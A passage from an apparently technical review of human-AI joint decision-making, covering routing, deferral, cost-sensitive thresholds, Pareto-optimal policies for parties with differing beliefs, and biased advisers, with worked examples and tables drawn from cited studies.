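|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (person) | 0.417 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 (best routing) | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 (machine) | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.425 |

The parties disagree only about patients with risks between 0.1 and 0.3, whom the person would treat and the machine would not. The best router sends those below 0.2 to the machine, which leaves them untreated, and those above 0.2 to the person, who treats them. This reduces the average loss to 0.400, about 6 per cent lower than either party's loss alone.

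Routing works here because the parties err in opposite directions. If the person's threshold were 0.1 and the machine's 0.15, both would wrongly treat a patient at 0.18, and no router could correct the mistake. When F is a mixture of the two parties' costs, the best threshold lies between theirs. It can lie outside that range only if F includes something that neither party takes into account, such as the cost of a hospital bed.

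### The single-agent benchmark

One decision-maker with a threshold of 0.2 makes the same decisions as the best router and also loses 0.400. To choose where to send a patient, the router must check whether the patient's risk is above 0.2. That check already determines the decision, so neither party is needed. The improvement from 0.425 to 0.400 comes entirely from correcting the threshold.

The hospital also can't get the improvement by combining the parties' answers without looking at the risk. If it treats whenever either party would, it follows the person's policy, and if it treats only when both would, it follows the machine's. Tossing a coin for each disputed patient also gives a loss of 0.425, because those patients have an average risk of 0.2, at which treating and not treating have the same expected loss.

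Correcting the objective often takes little work. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed how the costs of the possible errors determine the best threshold. If correct decisions have no cost, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, here 1/(1 + 4). Elkan recommended training a model on the data as they are and then using its probabilities to make each decision. A hospital whose model reports accurate probabilities can therefore change the objective without retraining the model.

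Some learning methods produce only a yes or a no, with the threshold at a probability of 50 per cent. Developers can move the threshold by changing the mix of training cases. To lower it to 20 per cent, they would keep every sick patient and a quarter of the healthy ones. Elkan argued that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, which is another reason to work from the probabilities.

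The right threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 per cent if it is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4 per cent. A single model that takes the amount into account would remove the need for a clerk's caution about large payments, though that caution might seem to complement a model with one fixed threshold.

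### When a second party is still useful

A second party can be useful when a hospital has bought a model that it cannot retrain and that reports only a recommended dose. With squared losses like those in the dose example, the best joint dose for every patient is θ times the machine's dose plus 1 − θ times the doctor's, which the hospital can calculate without knowing how either party chose its dose. A single model trained on F would do equally well if the hospital had one.

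A model that outputs only "treat" or "don't treat" offers no such opportunity if the person and the model apply thresholds to the same risk. The hospital would need another way to tell which disputed patients are at higher risk, and any gain would then come from that extra information.

The case for keeping a person involved is stronger when nobody can write down the full objective. Rastogi and colleagues note that it is often difficult or impractical to encode everything a human decision-maker cares about, such as a bank's relationship with a client. If developers can't specify F_H, they can't train a single model on F, so the loan officer has to supply that part of the objective case by case.

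Developers can sometimes infer a person's objective from their choices. Someone who starts treating patients at a risk of 10 per cent behaves as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. In more complicated settings, developers can use cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns from what the person does. But this inference assumes that the choices reflect what the person wants. If the person treats at 10 per cent because they misjudge the risk, the machine will learn a preference the person doesn't have.

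### Who chooses θ

Everything so far requires θ to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the human tendency to overweight rare disasters is a mistake, which economists dispute, the hospital should set θ to 1. F then equals F_M, so no joint policy can beat the machine's own policy while both parties have the same information.

A hospital that is unsure whether the doctor's weighting is a mistake could set θ to reflect that uncertainty. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that only average harm matters and a 30 per cent chance that the doctor's weighting is right, it minimises its expected loss by setting θ to 0.7. This works only if the two measures are on a comparable scale, and equal weights can still favour one side. In the yes-or-no example, θ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.15, which is closer to the person's 0.1 than to the machine's 0.3, because the person weights a miss 9 times as heavily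 as a false alarm and the machine only 2.33 times.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine acts for. In one case, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The uncertain rescue saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral. A machine that stands in for such a coordinator should be able to make the same choice.

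The designer of the rescue system, by contrast, settles many cases with one choice. Over 100 independent emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the uncertain one saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the uncertain option saves fewer than 100 at below half a per cent. A machine that acts for designers or regulators should therefore maximise the average outcome and ignore the spread in each case. In terms of F, Thoma's argument supports a θ close to 1 for a health authority that sets policy for thousands of patients, but allows a lower θ when a machine acts for one patient.

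The argument from large numbers depends on a clear difference in averages. Thoma also considers an uncertain rescue with a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 emergencies, always choosing it would have a nearly 50 per cent chance of saving fewer people in total than always choosing the certain rescue. It would take roughly 27,000 emergencies to bring that chance down to 1 per cent. The argument also assumes that the cases are independent. If one error in a model affects every patient, having many patients does little to reduce the risk.

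Users could set θ for themselves. Thoma suggests that machines acting for individuals should have adjustable risk settings, because reasonable people differ over how much risk to accept. If designers don't know a user's attitude, they could adopt the most cautious one that a reasonable person might hold. But individual settings can leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that owners of self-driving cars may each choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer everyone to choose a considerate one.

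### When the parties have different beliefs

Two parties can also disagree about the probabilities even after sharing everything they know. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what a machine should do if it acts for two such parties. The paper's examples are couples with a household robot and countries that share a powerful AI system, but the mathematics applies to any two parties with their own beliefs and goals. Critch measures benefits, or utility, so higher is now better.

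A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make both parties better off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that these are exactly the policies that maximise

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and sum to 1. Here E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility calculated with the first party's own probabilities. The proof relies on the machine being able to choose at random between policies at the start. This makes the set of achievable results convex, so every point on its outer edge is the best one for some pair of weights.

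When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in the mixture F. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers this case. When their beliefs differ, the weights have to change as the machine observes the world. After each observation, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation, so parties that predict better gain influence.

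Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, more than the 20 from an even split.

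The shifting weights produce this policy. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A robot that kept the original weights would split the cake whatever its colour, and no other fixed weights would give both parties 27.

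The same rule would lower a doctor's weight for misjudging risk but not for dreading disaster. Suppose the model puts the risk of grave illness at 5 per cent and the doctor puts it at 11 per cent. They start with equal weights, and 5 of the next 100 patients become gravely ill. That record is about 9.5 times as probable under the model's estimate as under the doctor's, so the model's weight becomes about 9.5 times the doctor's. If the doctor also puts the risk at 5 per cent but counts disasters more heavily when deciding, the two predict equally well and their weights stay equal.

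A party that predicts badly also loses influence over goals. The doctor who overestimated the risk would have less say over how much worse a death is than a side effect, even though the 100 patients provided no evidence about that. Critch acknowledges that the result is somewhat counterintuitive but shows that the parties must accept it or give up a deal that both would prefer.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that follows the rule as it moves around a simulated frozen lake with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed every move would succeed, while the second believed the agent had a 20 per cent chance of slipping on each move. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. Each successful move multiplied the first party's relative weight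 by 1/0.8. After eight moves that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards the first party's goal.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party would expect at each step. The second party's expectation stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In a world with slips, the first slip immediately reduced the first party's weight to zero, because that party had thought slips were impossible. Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party may want to abandon the agreement at such a moment. The experiment confirms that the rule works as intended in a small artificial world, but does not test whether real parties would stick to it.

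### Whether a bet counts as a gain

Alice and Bob's deal is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs, but it looks worse when a third person scores it by a single set of probabilities. If the true chance that the cake looks red is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q). Their total is 30 whatever q is, compared with 40 if they split the cake evenly. The deal therefore scores lower on F, and an organisation that gives them equal weight and scores policies by what actually happens would choose the even split.

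*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives a reason to be suspicious of such deals. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, an exchange makes both better off, because "tastes cannot be wrong". If they exchange money because they disagree about the future price of oil, at least one of them has a mistaken belief. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require not only that everyone prefers the deal, as is usual, but also that there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer it.

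The cake deal fails this test because Alice prefers it to an even split only if q is above 2/3, and Bob only if q is below 1/3. People with different beliefs can still share risk under the test. In another of the paper's examples, an inventor thinks a new company has a 90 per cent chance of success but can't bear to risk $1 million on it. An investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent is willing to provide the money in return for half the profit. The deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on 90 per cent.

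Agreement between a doctor and a model can hide the same problem. Suppose the doctor recommends treatment above a risk of 2 per cent and the model above 6 per cent. The doctor estimates a patient's risk at 3 per cent and the model at 8 per cent, so both recommend treatment. Their agreement passes the test, because both would recommend treatment at 8 per cent, but they would disagree if the risk were known to be 3 per cent. Agreement is safer when tastes are the same. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a reform gives both Ann and Bob a utility of 30 in a good state of the world and −70 in a bad one. If Ann gives the good state a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.3, both reject the reform, and both would also reject it at any probability in between.

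*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a planner who respects every unanimous preference can't give everyone a positive weight unless people's predictions partly agree. Even slightly different beliefs can force the planner to follow one person alone. Critch's machine avoids this result by using Alice's probabilities for Alice's utility and Bob's for Bob's, rather than one belief for everyone. This is also why it will settle their bet.

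Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights, just as the mixture argument does not determine θ. Critch points out that a policy that serves only one party is Pareto optimal too, and that a party will refuse a deal if it could do better alone. Parties may also misreport their beliefs or goals to gain influence. A loan officer who wanted fewer risky loans could claim to dread defaults twice as much as they do, and a machine that accepted the claim would turn away more applicants.

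## Joint policies computed from data

In the dose example, a compromise beat both parties because the overall objective, F, lay between theirs. Rastogi and colleagues studied policies computed from data by fitting a machine and a simulated human to the same artificial cases and combining their decisions. The combination beat both parties on F, but they chose it using the true outcomes. Other researchers have built joint policies that divide the work before the outcome is known.

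### A simulation with two objectives

Each artificial case has ten features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The target is their sum plus noise from the same distribution. Both parties predict the target with a weighted sum of the features, and the loss is the squared error. Rastogi and colleagues fitted each party's rule to 8,000 training cases and combined the two on 2,000 new ones.

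The machine minimises F_M, the average squared error. The simulated human minimises a weighted version:

F_H = (1/n) Σ vᵢ · (squared error)ᵢ

vᵢ = 1 + [(3 − 3b)/(a² − a + 1)] · [3i²/n² − 2(a + 1)i/n + a]

Here n is the number of cases, a is the point where the probability-weighting curve crosses the line w(p) = p, and b controls how curved it is. If b is 1, every weight is 1 and the human has the same objective as the machine. If b is below 1, the curve has the inverted S shape found in people.

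The index i is best read as the rank of the loss, from smallest to largest. The formula for vᵢ is the slope of the weighting curve in Liu and colleagues' human risk, and i/n is the share of cases with no greater loss. If i were a case's position in the file, shuffling the file would change the human's objective. Rastogi and colleagues set a to 0.5 and varied b. At b = 0.3, which Liu and colleagues consider close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for large losses, the smallest and largest losses get a weight of about 2.4 and the middle one gets 0.3.

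The overall objective, F, was the mixture described earlier, with weight θ on F_M. For each test case, Rastogi and colleagues chose the human's share of the decision, between 0 and 1, to minimise F. Averaged over five runs, the joint policy scored better than either party alone whenever their objectives differed. The across-case measure (the variance of the shares) was relatively high and the within-case measure was low, so most cases went almost wholly to one party. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that when the parties' objectives differ, routing each case to one party works better than blending their decisions. They called this somewhat unintuitive, since F itself blends the two objectives.

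### How much of the gain comes from knowing the outcomes

Rastogi and colleagues calculated the shares on the test cases, using the true targets. These are oracle weights, so the joint policy could not do worse than the better party. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the oracle weights from that of the two objectives, but the set-up is simple enough for us to do so. The calculations that follow are not in the paper.

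Any weighted sum of the ten features makes errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a worse rule makes the curve wider without changing its shape. Because the human's weights depend only on how the losses rank, F_H is the same multiple of F_M for every rule, about 1.41 when b is 0.3. The human and the machine therefore rank all possible rules the same way. With unlimited data, both would arrive at the true formula, which also minimises F for any θ, so they don't need to compromise as the parties in the dose example do.

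The fitted rules still differ slightly, because 8,000 cases contain some random error and the two parties respond to it differently. At b = 0.3, their predictions for a new case differ by about 0.013 on average. The noise in the target averages about 0.8 in size, roughly sixty times as large, so the target lies between the two predictions in only about 11 of the 2,000 test cases.

This is why the oracle weights favoured routing. If the target is above both predictions, the higher one is closer and any blend is worse. The value of θ does not affect the choice, since a smaller error on any case improves both F_M and F_H. But nobody could make the choice in advance. The noise is unrelated to the features, so the features are almost no help in telling which of two nearly identical predictions will be closer.

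No rule that uses only the features can have an average squared error below 1, because the noise alone contributes 1. The machine's average is about 1.001, and the joint policy's is about 0.99, which is lower than the true formula's expected error.

Two parties with the same objective would gain even more from oracle weights. If two machines both minimise average squared error but learn from separate sets of 8,000 cases, their predictions differ by about 0.039 on average, and oracle weights lower the error to about 0.97. That is roughly three times the gain from combining the machine with the simulated human.

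Rastogi and colleagues caution that their joint decision-maker is idealised, and that a real one may be less accurate because people decide inefficiently. But even a perfectly efficient person would not know the outcomes. The simulation is useful for calculating an upper limit, but it provides no evidence that different objectives improve a joint decision.

### The same simulation with different information

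Rastogi and colleagues also simulated parties who had the same objective but saw different features. Most of the gains from combining their predictions would remain without oracle weights, which are chosen using knowledge of the outcome. Suppose each party sees five of the ten features, with no overlap. Each has an average squared error of about 6, of which 5 comes from the missing features and 1 from the noise. The simple average of their predictions has an error of 3.5.

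Adding the two predictions works better than blending them, because it recovers the full sum of the features and lowers the error to 1. The paper's framework excludes this because it requires the joint decision to lie between the two parties' decisions. The restriction matters most when one party knows much more than the other. If the human sees nine features and the machine sees only the tenth, the human's error is 2, and the best fixed blend, which gives the human's prediction 90 per cent of the weight, lowers it only to 1.9.

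As the parties shared more features, the oracle weights moved from blending towards routing. Rastogi and colleagues took this as a reason to consider routing when two parties have largely the same information. The distance between the predictions also explains this pattern. The target falls between them in about 45 per cent of cases when the parties share no features and in 33 per cent when they share eight. In the simulation with two objectives, it falls between them in about half a per cent of cases.

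An organisation that followed this advice without knowing the outcomes could do worse than one that blended. With eight shared features, each party has an error of 2. A router that uses only the shared features has no basis for picking the closer party, so its error is also 2. An equal blend has an error of 1.5.

### When two objectives produce different rules

The objectives agreed in the simulation because a weighted sum could fit every case. Liu and colleagues also constructed data that a weighted sum cannot fit in every case. The data had five features, and they added an extra amount to the target for the 5 per cent of cases with the highest values of the first feature. A rule that minimises average loss mostly fits the majority, while a rule that minimises human risk accepts larger errors for the majority to avoid very large ones for the minority.

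Here the two objectives have different best rules, so a compromise could score higher than either rule on an F that combines the objectives. Liu and colleagues compared the rules but did not combine them. The conflict would disappear if the parties could use a separate formula for the minority, because one model would then fit both groups.

With real data, minimising human risk and minimising average loss may produce similar models. Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to classify faces in photographs as male or female. Accuracy was 87.5 per cent with human risk and 87.7 per cent with average loss. The difference in false-negative rates between white people and others was 4.4 percentage points with human risk and 5.0 with average loss. Across ten training runs, those differences had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the 0.6-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

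The earlier example of two treatment thresholds showed that a better model does not remove the disagreement in a yes-or-no decision. Simulating treatment decisions would therefore test divergent objectives better than simulating a task in which both parties try to predict the same number.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method for training a router to assign cases before their outcomes are known. Developers start with past cases for which they have the facts, the person's decision and the outcome. They train a model on the facts and outcomes, then score both the model and the person on each past case. They train the router to predict, from the facts alone, which of the two will do better. The router sends each new case to whichever has the better expected score. Developers test the whole system on cases kept out of training.

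A router trained this way could achieve the gain in the two-threshold treatment example, but so could a single model with the right threshold. The example is typical because developers have to specify F before they can train the router. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) describes deferral methods as deciding when to defer given a loss, an expert and a protocol for working together. Developers who can write down the loss can usually train the model on it too, so the person has to contribute information or skill that the model lacks for the pair to do better than the model alone.

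Deferral can also fail when the person's behavior changes. The router learns from past decisions, so it may keep sending cases to a doctor whose treatment threshold has since changed. The "wavy" response to rare events that Horvitz and Plonsky described would cause this problem if doctors show it.

### Training the model and the router together

A model trained on its own may waste effort on cases that the router will send to a person. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, therefore trained the model and the router together. In one method, they minimised

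loss(Y, q · person's answer + (1 − q) · model's answer) + c · q

where Y is the right answer, q is the router's output, between 0 and 1, and c is the cost of asking the person. When q is close to 1, the model's answer has little effect on the loss. Training then improves the model mainly on the cases it will have to handle alone.

This method blends the person's and the model's answers during training, but in use it sends each case to one or the other. The system consults the person if q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's confidence in its answer. If q is 0.4 and the model's confidence is 60 per cent, that product is 0.36, which is less than q, so the system consults the person. If the confidence is 90 per cent, the product is 0.54, and the model decides.

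Their other method estimates the value of the person's answer before the person is asked. One model predicts the outcome, a second predicts what the person will say, and a third predicts the outcome given what the person says. Suppose 100 patients each have a 5 per cent risk of the dangerous infection. The model would send them all home, causing an average of 5 units of harm per patient. A doctor who examined them would treat 10, including 4 of the 5 who are infected. Treatment would cause 60 units of harm and the missed infection would cause 100, for an average of 1.6 per patient. Consulting the doctor would therefore prevent an average of 3.4 units of harm per patient, and is worthwhile if it uses resources worth less than that.

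Now suppose the doctor learns nothing from the examination and would treat all 100 because a 5 per cent risk seems too high. The system can predict that answer, which gives no information about who is infected. If F is average harm, consulting this doctor has no value, however strongly the doctor feels about rare disasters.

Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on people's recorded answers. In the first task, volunteers from the Galaxy Zoo project sorted pictures of galaxies into five classes. The human answer came from one volunteer and the right answer from the consensus of more than 30. In the second task, pathologists working under realistic time pressure looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The right answers came from an expert with unlimited time.

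Wilder and colleagues report that their teams outperformed both people and machines alone in both tasks. Training the model and router together, rather than one after the other, helped more when the model was small, because a small model can't handle every case well and it matters more which cases it learns. For galaxies, joint training reduced the loss of the method that estimates the value of asking by 39 per cent when the networks had one layer, but by only about 9 per cent when they had two, averaged over a range of penalties for consulting a person.

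In the cancer task, more than 68 per cent of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10 per cent of the images. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29 per cent in that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. The jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one in another group, where the pathologists were almost always right. Overall, joint training reduced the loss by 2 per cent. The team gained because people and the model had difficulty with different images, which is a difference in skill.

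Wilder and colleagues also tested counting a missed cancer twice as heavily as a false alarm. With the first method and two-layer networks, joint training then had up to 10 per cent less loss than separate training, whereas the two had tied when the errors counted equally. With the second method, the reduction was up to 4.8 per cent. Wilder and colleagues suggest that training a model for the team helps more when the model has to prioritise which errors to avoid.

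This part of the experiment comes closest to a difference in objectives, but it changed F for the whole team. The researchers retrained the machine for the new costs and reused the pathologists' old answers. They did not measure how the pathologists weighed a missed cancer against a false alarm. The test set had only 127 images, and some of the differences for the second method were not statistically significant.

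### When records show only one outcome

A bank knows whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. With records like these, developers cannot simply score the person and the model on every past decision. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended deferral to such records.

The method weights each recorded outcome by the inverse of the probability that people would choose the action that led to it. If loan officers accepted 20 per cent of applicants with a certain profile, each accepted applicant counts five times, once for themselves and four times for similar applicants who were refused. The weighted records are used to estimate what would happen if an algorithm accepted everyone with that profile. The router then compares this estimate with the loan officers' actual results,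 minus the cost of their time.

The method assumes that the file contains everything that influenced both the officers' decisions and the outcomes. If officers accepted the 20 per cent who seemed most reliable in an interview, the estimate would be too favourable to an algorithm that accepts everyone. The assumption rules out one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved, which is that the person has information the machine lacks.

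To test the method, Gao and colleagues needed to know the result of every possible action, so they converted labelling tasks into decisions. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the correct label and 0 otherwise. In one test, five online workers classified passages from biomedical journals. The table gives total points on 300 test passages, after deducting points for each decision made by a human. The last column follows from the best worker's accuracy of 93 per cent and is not in the paper.

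| Cost per human decision | Random worker | Algorithm | Team with random worker | Team that chooses the worker | Best worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 231 | 250 | 270 | 279 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 231 | 238 | 257 | 264 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 231 | 240 | 245 | 249 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 231 | 230 | 230 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 231 | 231 | 230 | 129 |

When the cost of human time was set to zero, the team with a random worker only tied with the workers. At costs of 0.05 and 0.1 it beat both the workers and the algorithm, although its lead at 0.05 was within the margin of error. At higher costs it left almost everything to the algorithm. The gains at 0.05 and 0.1 therefore came partly from saving human time. If F counted only correct labels, the team would not have passed the test for complementarity.

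Gao and colleagues got higher scores by letting the router choose among the workers, whose accuracy ranged from 64 to 93 per cent. The router avoided the weakest one, but always asking the most accurate worker would have scored higher still at each of the three lowest costs. The comparison with a random worker therefore overstates the team's benefit to an organisation that knows who its best people are.

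The strongest result came from another set of labels, made by 18 workers, with a cost of 0.3 per human decision. The team scored 79.2, compared with 66.5 for the algorithm and 53.8 for the workers. Training the model and the router separately gave a score of 77.1.

In a third test, the workers judged whether Twitter posts were hateful or offensive. Gao and colleagues added the assumption that people are right when they nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of post. This was reasonable for their data, because people earned an average of 0.48 points out of a possible 0.5 on posts where the estimated probability of one decision was above 99 per cent. They earned an average of 0.04 on posts where it was between 50 and 60 per cent.

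With half the data used for training, the assumption raised the algorithm's score from 92 to 152. The jointly trained team's score rose from 85 to 146, still slightly below the algorithm's. The separately trained team scored the same as the algorithm. People's past decisions had contributed a great deal, but the algorithm could learn from them without consulting anyone about new posts.

In a revision from November 2025, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and De-Arteaga presented a method that tolerates errors in the models of human behaviour and rewards. They report that it significantly outperformed either people or algorithms working alone, and that sending only a small fraction of cases to people could produce substantial gains. They attribute the gains to differences in how people and algorithms behave. Such differences need not reflect different objectives, and in the 2023 tests the workers and the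 algorithm were both scored on finding the correct label.

### When the person can ignore the machine

A router has the authority to decide who handles a case, but a doctor using a diagnostic model usually makes the final decision and can ignore the model's advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, by Amin, Yin and Khanna, deals with this situation. In their model of human behaviour, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they accept the machine's advice with probability

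r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the machine disagrees with them).

A machine that often contradicts people when they feel sure therefore has less influence in the cases where they need help. Suppose that in the unsure cases the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the machine 10 per cent. If the machine disagrees with the person in 30 per cent of confident cases, the person accepts its advice in 70 per cent of unsure ones. The team's error rate in the unsure cases is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 per cent. Reducing the disagreement to 10 per cent would lower that error rate to 13 per cent. But if the extra agreement raised the machine's own error rate in the unsure cases to 20 per cent, the team's would rise to 22 per cent.

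Such disagreement may arise because the doctor and the model have different objectives. A model that minimises average harm would repeatedly recommend that a cautious doctor send patients home, and under this rule the doctor would also pay less attention to it in other cases. The rule is an assumption based on earlier studies of trust, so these calculations show what would follow from it but don't test whether doctors behave this way.

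Amin and colleagues proved that a single logistic regression, a simple statistical model, faces a trade-off when the best rule for agreeing with people differs from the best rule for helping them. They proposed using two specialist models. One learns to agree with people when they are confident, and the other learns to be right when they are unsure. For the two training losses combined, the improvement over the best single model is at least

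½ · κ · μ · p(1 − p) · D²

where p is the share of confident cases, D is the distance between the specialists' parameters and μ measures how sharply the losses curve. The factor κ is 2α − 1, where α is people's accuracy when they are confident. If confident people are right 90 per cent of the time, κ is 0.8. If they are only guessing, κ is 0 and the formula guarantees no improvement. The term p(1 − p) is largest when half the cases are of each kind. A more flexible single model could in principle behave like either specialist depending on the case, much as larger models in Wilder and colleagues' experiments had less need of joint training.

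To test the idea, Amin and colleagues used pictures of five everyday objects and five breeds of dog. People are usually confident and accurate about the objects but less so about the breeds. The researchers simulated people's answers from 4,644 real judgements, then simulated how people would respond to advice. People alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

| Source of advice | Machine alone (% correct) | Team (% correct) |
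|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Model trained to agree with confident people | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Model trained to help unsure people | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Two specialists, the more confident one advising | 82.6 | 75.1 |

Two of the five teams beat both the person and the machine that advised them: one used the model trained to help unsure people, and the other used the single model trained for the team. The team with the two specialists was the most accurate, but it fails the test for complementarity because the specialists were 7.5 percentage points more accurate without the person. Neither specialist reached 62 per cent alone, so most of their accuracy together came from combining two machines with different strengths. Amin and colleagues had stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave people room to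 contribute.

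## Models in which a biased or misaligned partner helps

A partner who sees things differently can help even when the overall objective, F, leaves out the partner's own goals. Political scientists have studied this in human advisers. Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision-maker with imperfect advice can have good reason to choose biased sources. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral adviser can't give. If a minister who favours almost every military operation opposes one, something is probably wrong with it. The leader can notice the warning only if they know which way the minister is biased.

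More recent models apply similar reasoning to groups of people and machines. In some, advisers hold wrong beliefs about how common a problem is. In others, an algorithm with different preferences narrows a person's options.

### Advisers who can only say yes or no

*Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs* (Seo, Raman and Varshney, 2019) studies a group in which several advisers each report yes or no to one decider. The decider combines the reports with a private observation and makes the final decision. The advisers could be people and the decider an algorithm.

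To put their main example in medical terms, suppose 30 per cent of patients are ill. Two doctors and a model each take a separate reading from the same patient. Readings follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 1 for ill patients and on 0 for healthy ones, so the two groups overlap heavily. A miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and F is the share of patients the decider misdiagnoses.

An adviser who believes that a share q of patients are ill minimises expected cost by reporting "ill" whenever

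f(y | ill) / f(y | healthy) > c_FA(1 − q) / (c_miss · q)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the reading y is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. On the right, c_FA and c_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With these bell curves and equal costs, the rule is to report "ill" if y is above 1/2 + ln((1 − q)/q). An adviser who correctly believes that 30 per cent of patients are ill therefore uses a threshold of 1.35.

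The decider applies the same rule after updating its own belief, q₀, on the reports:

updated odds of illness = q₀/(1 − q₀) × the product, over advisers, of P(report | ill)/P(report | healthy)

The decider doesn't know the advisers' beliefs, so it calculates these probabilities as if the advisers shared its own belief. Seo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that nobody can infer a person's exact belief from a single yes or no.

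Seo and colleagues found that the group can do better when its members hold certain false beliefs than when everyone knows that 30 per cent of patients are ill. In the better combination, the advisers believe that 39.6 per cent are ill and the decider believes that 73.7 per cent are.

| Advisers' belief | Decider's belief | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 74% | 20.4% |
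| 40% | 30% | 20.2% |
| 40% | 74% | 19.2% |

The paper does not state the figure of 20.2 per cent, but its formulas give it, along with an error rate of 25.3 per cent for someone who works alone with the true belief. Every group in the table therefore passes the test for complementarity, including the one in which everyone holds the true belief. Most of the gain comes from having three separate readings. The incorrect beliefs reduce the remaining errors by about 3 per cent, and only if the advisers and the decider both hold them.

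### Why true beliefs are not the best ones

A yes-or-no report leaves out most of what the adviser saw. Advisers who know the true share of patients who are ill report "healthy" for 91 per cent of healthy patients but also for 64 per cent of ill ones, so the decider learns little from a "healthy" report. If they wrongly believe that 40 per cent are ill, they lower their threshold from 1.35 to 0.92 and catch 53 per cent of ill patients instead of 36. Their own error rate rises from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent, but their reports are more useful to the decider.

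Seo and colleagues proved that the best belief for an adviser satisfies

q/(1 − q) = π/(1 − π) × (reduction in final misses) / (increase in final false alarms)

where π is the true share of ill patients. The last two quantities describe what happens to the decider's error rates when this adviser reports "ill" instead of "healthy". In the example, that change makes the decider 46 percentage points less likely to miss an ill patient and 30 points more likely to raise a false alarm about a healthy one. The ratio of 1.53 raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.66, which corresponds to a belief of 39.6 per cent. For an adviser who decided alone, both changes would be 100 points and the true belief would be best.

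The decider's strange belief compensates for its misreading of the advisers. The next table, also calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the probability of illness the decider reaches when the advisers believe it is 40 per cent.

| Reports | Correct probability | Decider who starts at 30% | Decider who starts at 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "healthy" | 12% | 17% | 11% |
| One of each | 42% | 55% | 44% |
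| Both "ill" | 79% | 88% | 83% |

A decider who starts at 74 per cent assumes that the advisers do too. Such advisers would report "ill" very readily, so the decider treats a "healthy" report as strong evidence. This mistake almost cancels the error in its starting point. A decider who starts at the true figure also misreads the reports, but has no opposite error to cancel the misreading, so it ends up too inclined to call patients ill.

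The decider therefore needs a false belief only because it misunderstands its advisers. If it knew both the true share of ill patients and the advisers' actual threshold, the error rate would be 19.1 per cent, slightly lower than with the best combination of false beliefs. The advisers' bias would still help, because they could still report only yes or no. If they could pass on their readings instead, the error rate would fall to 16.7 per cent with no bias. This improvement is about five times as large as the one from the false beliefs.

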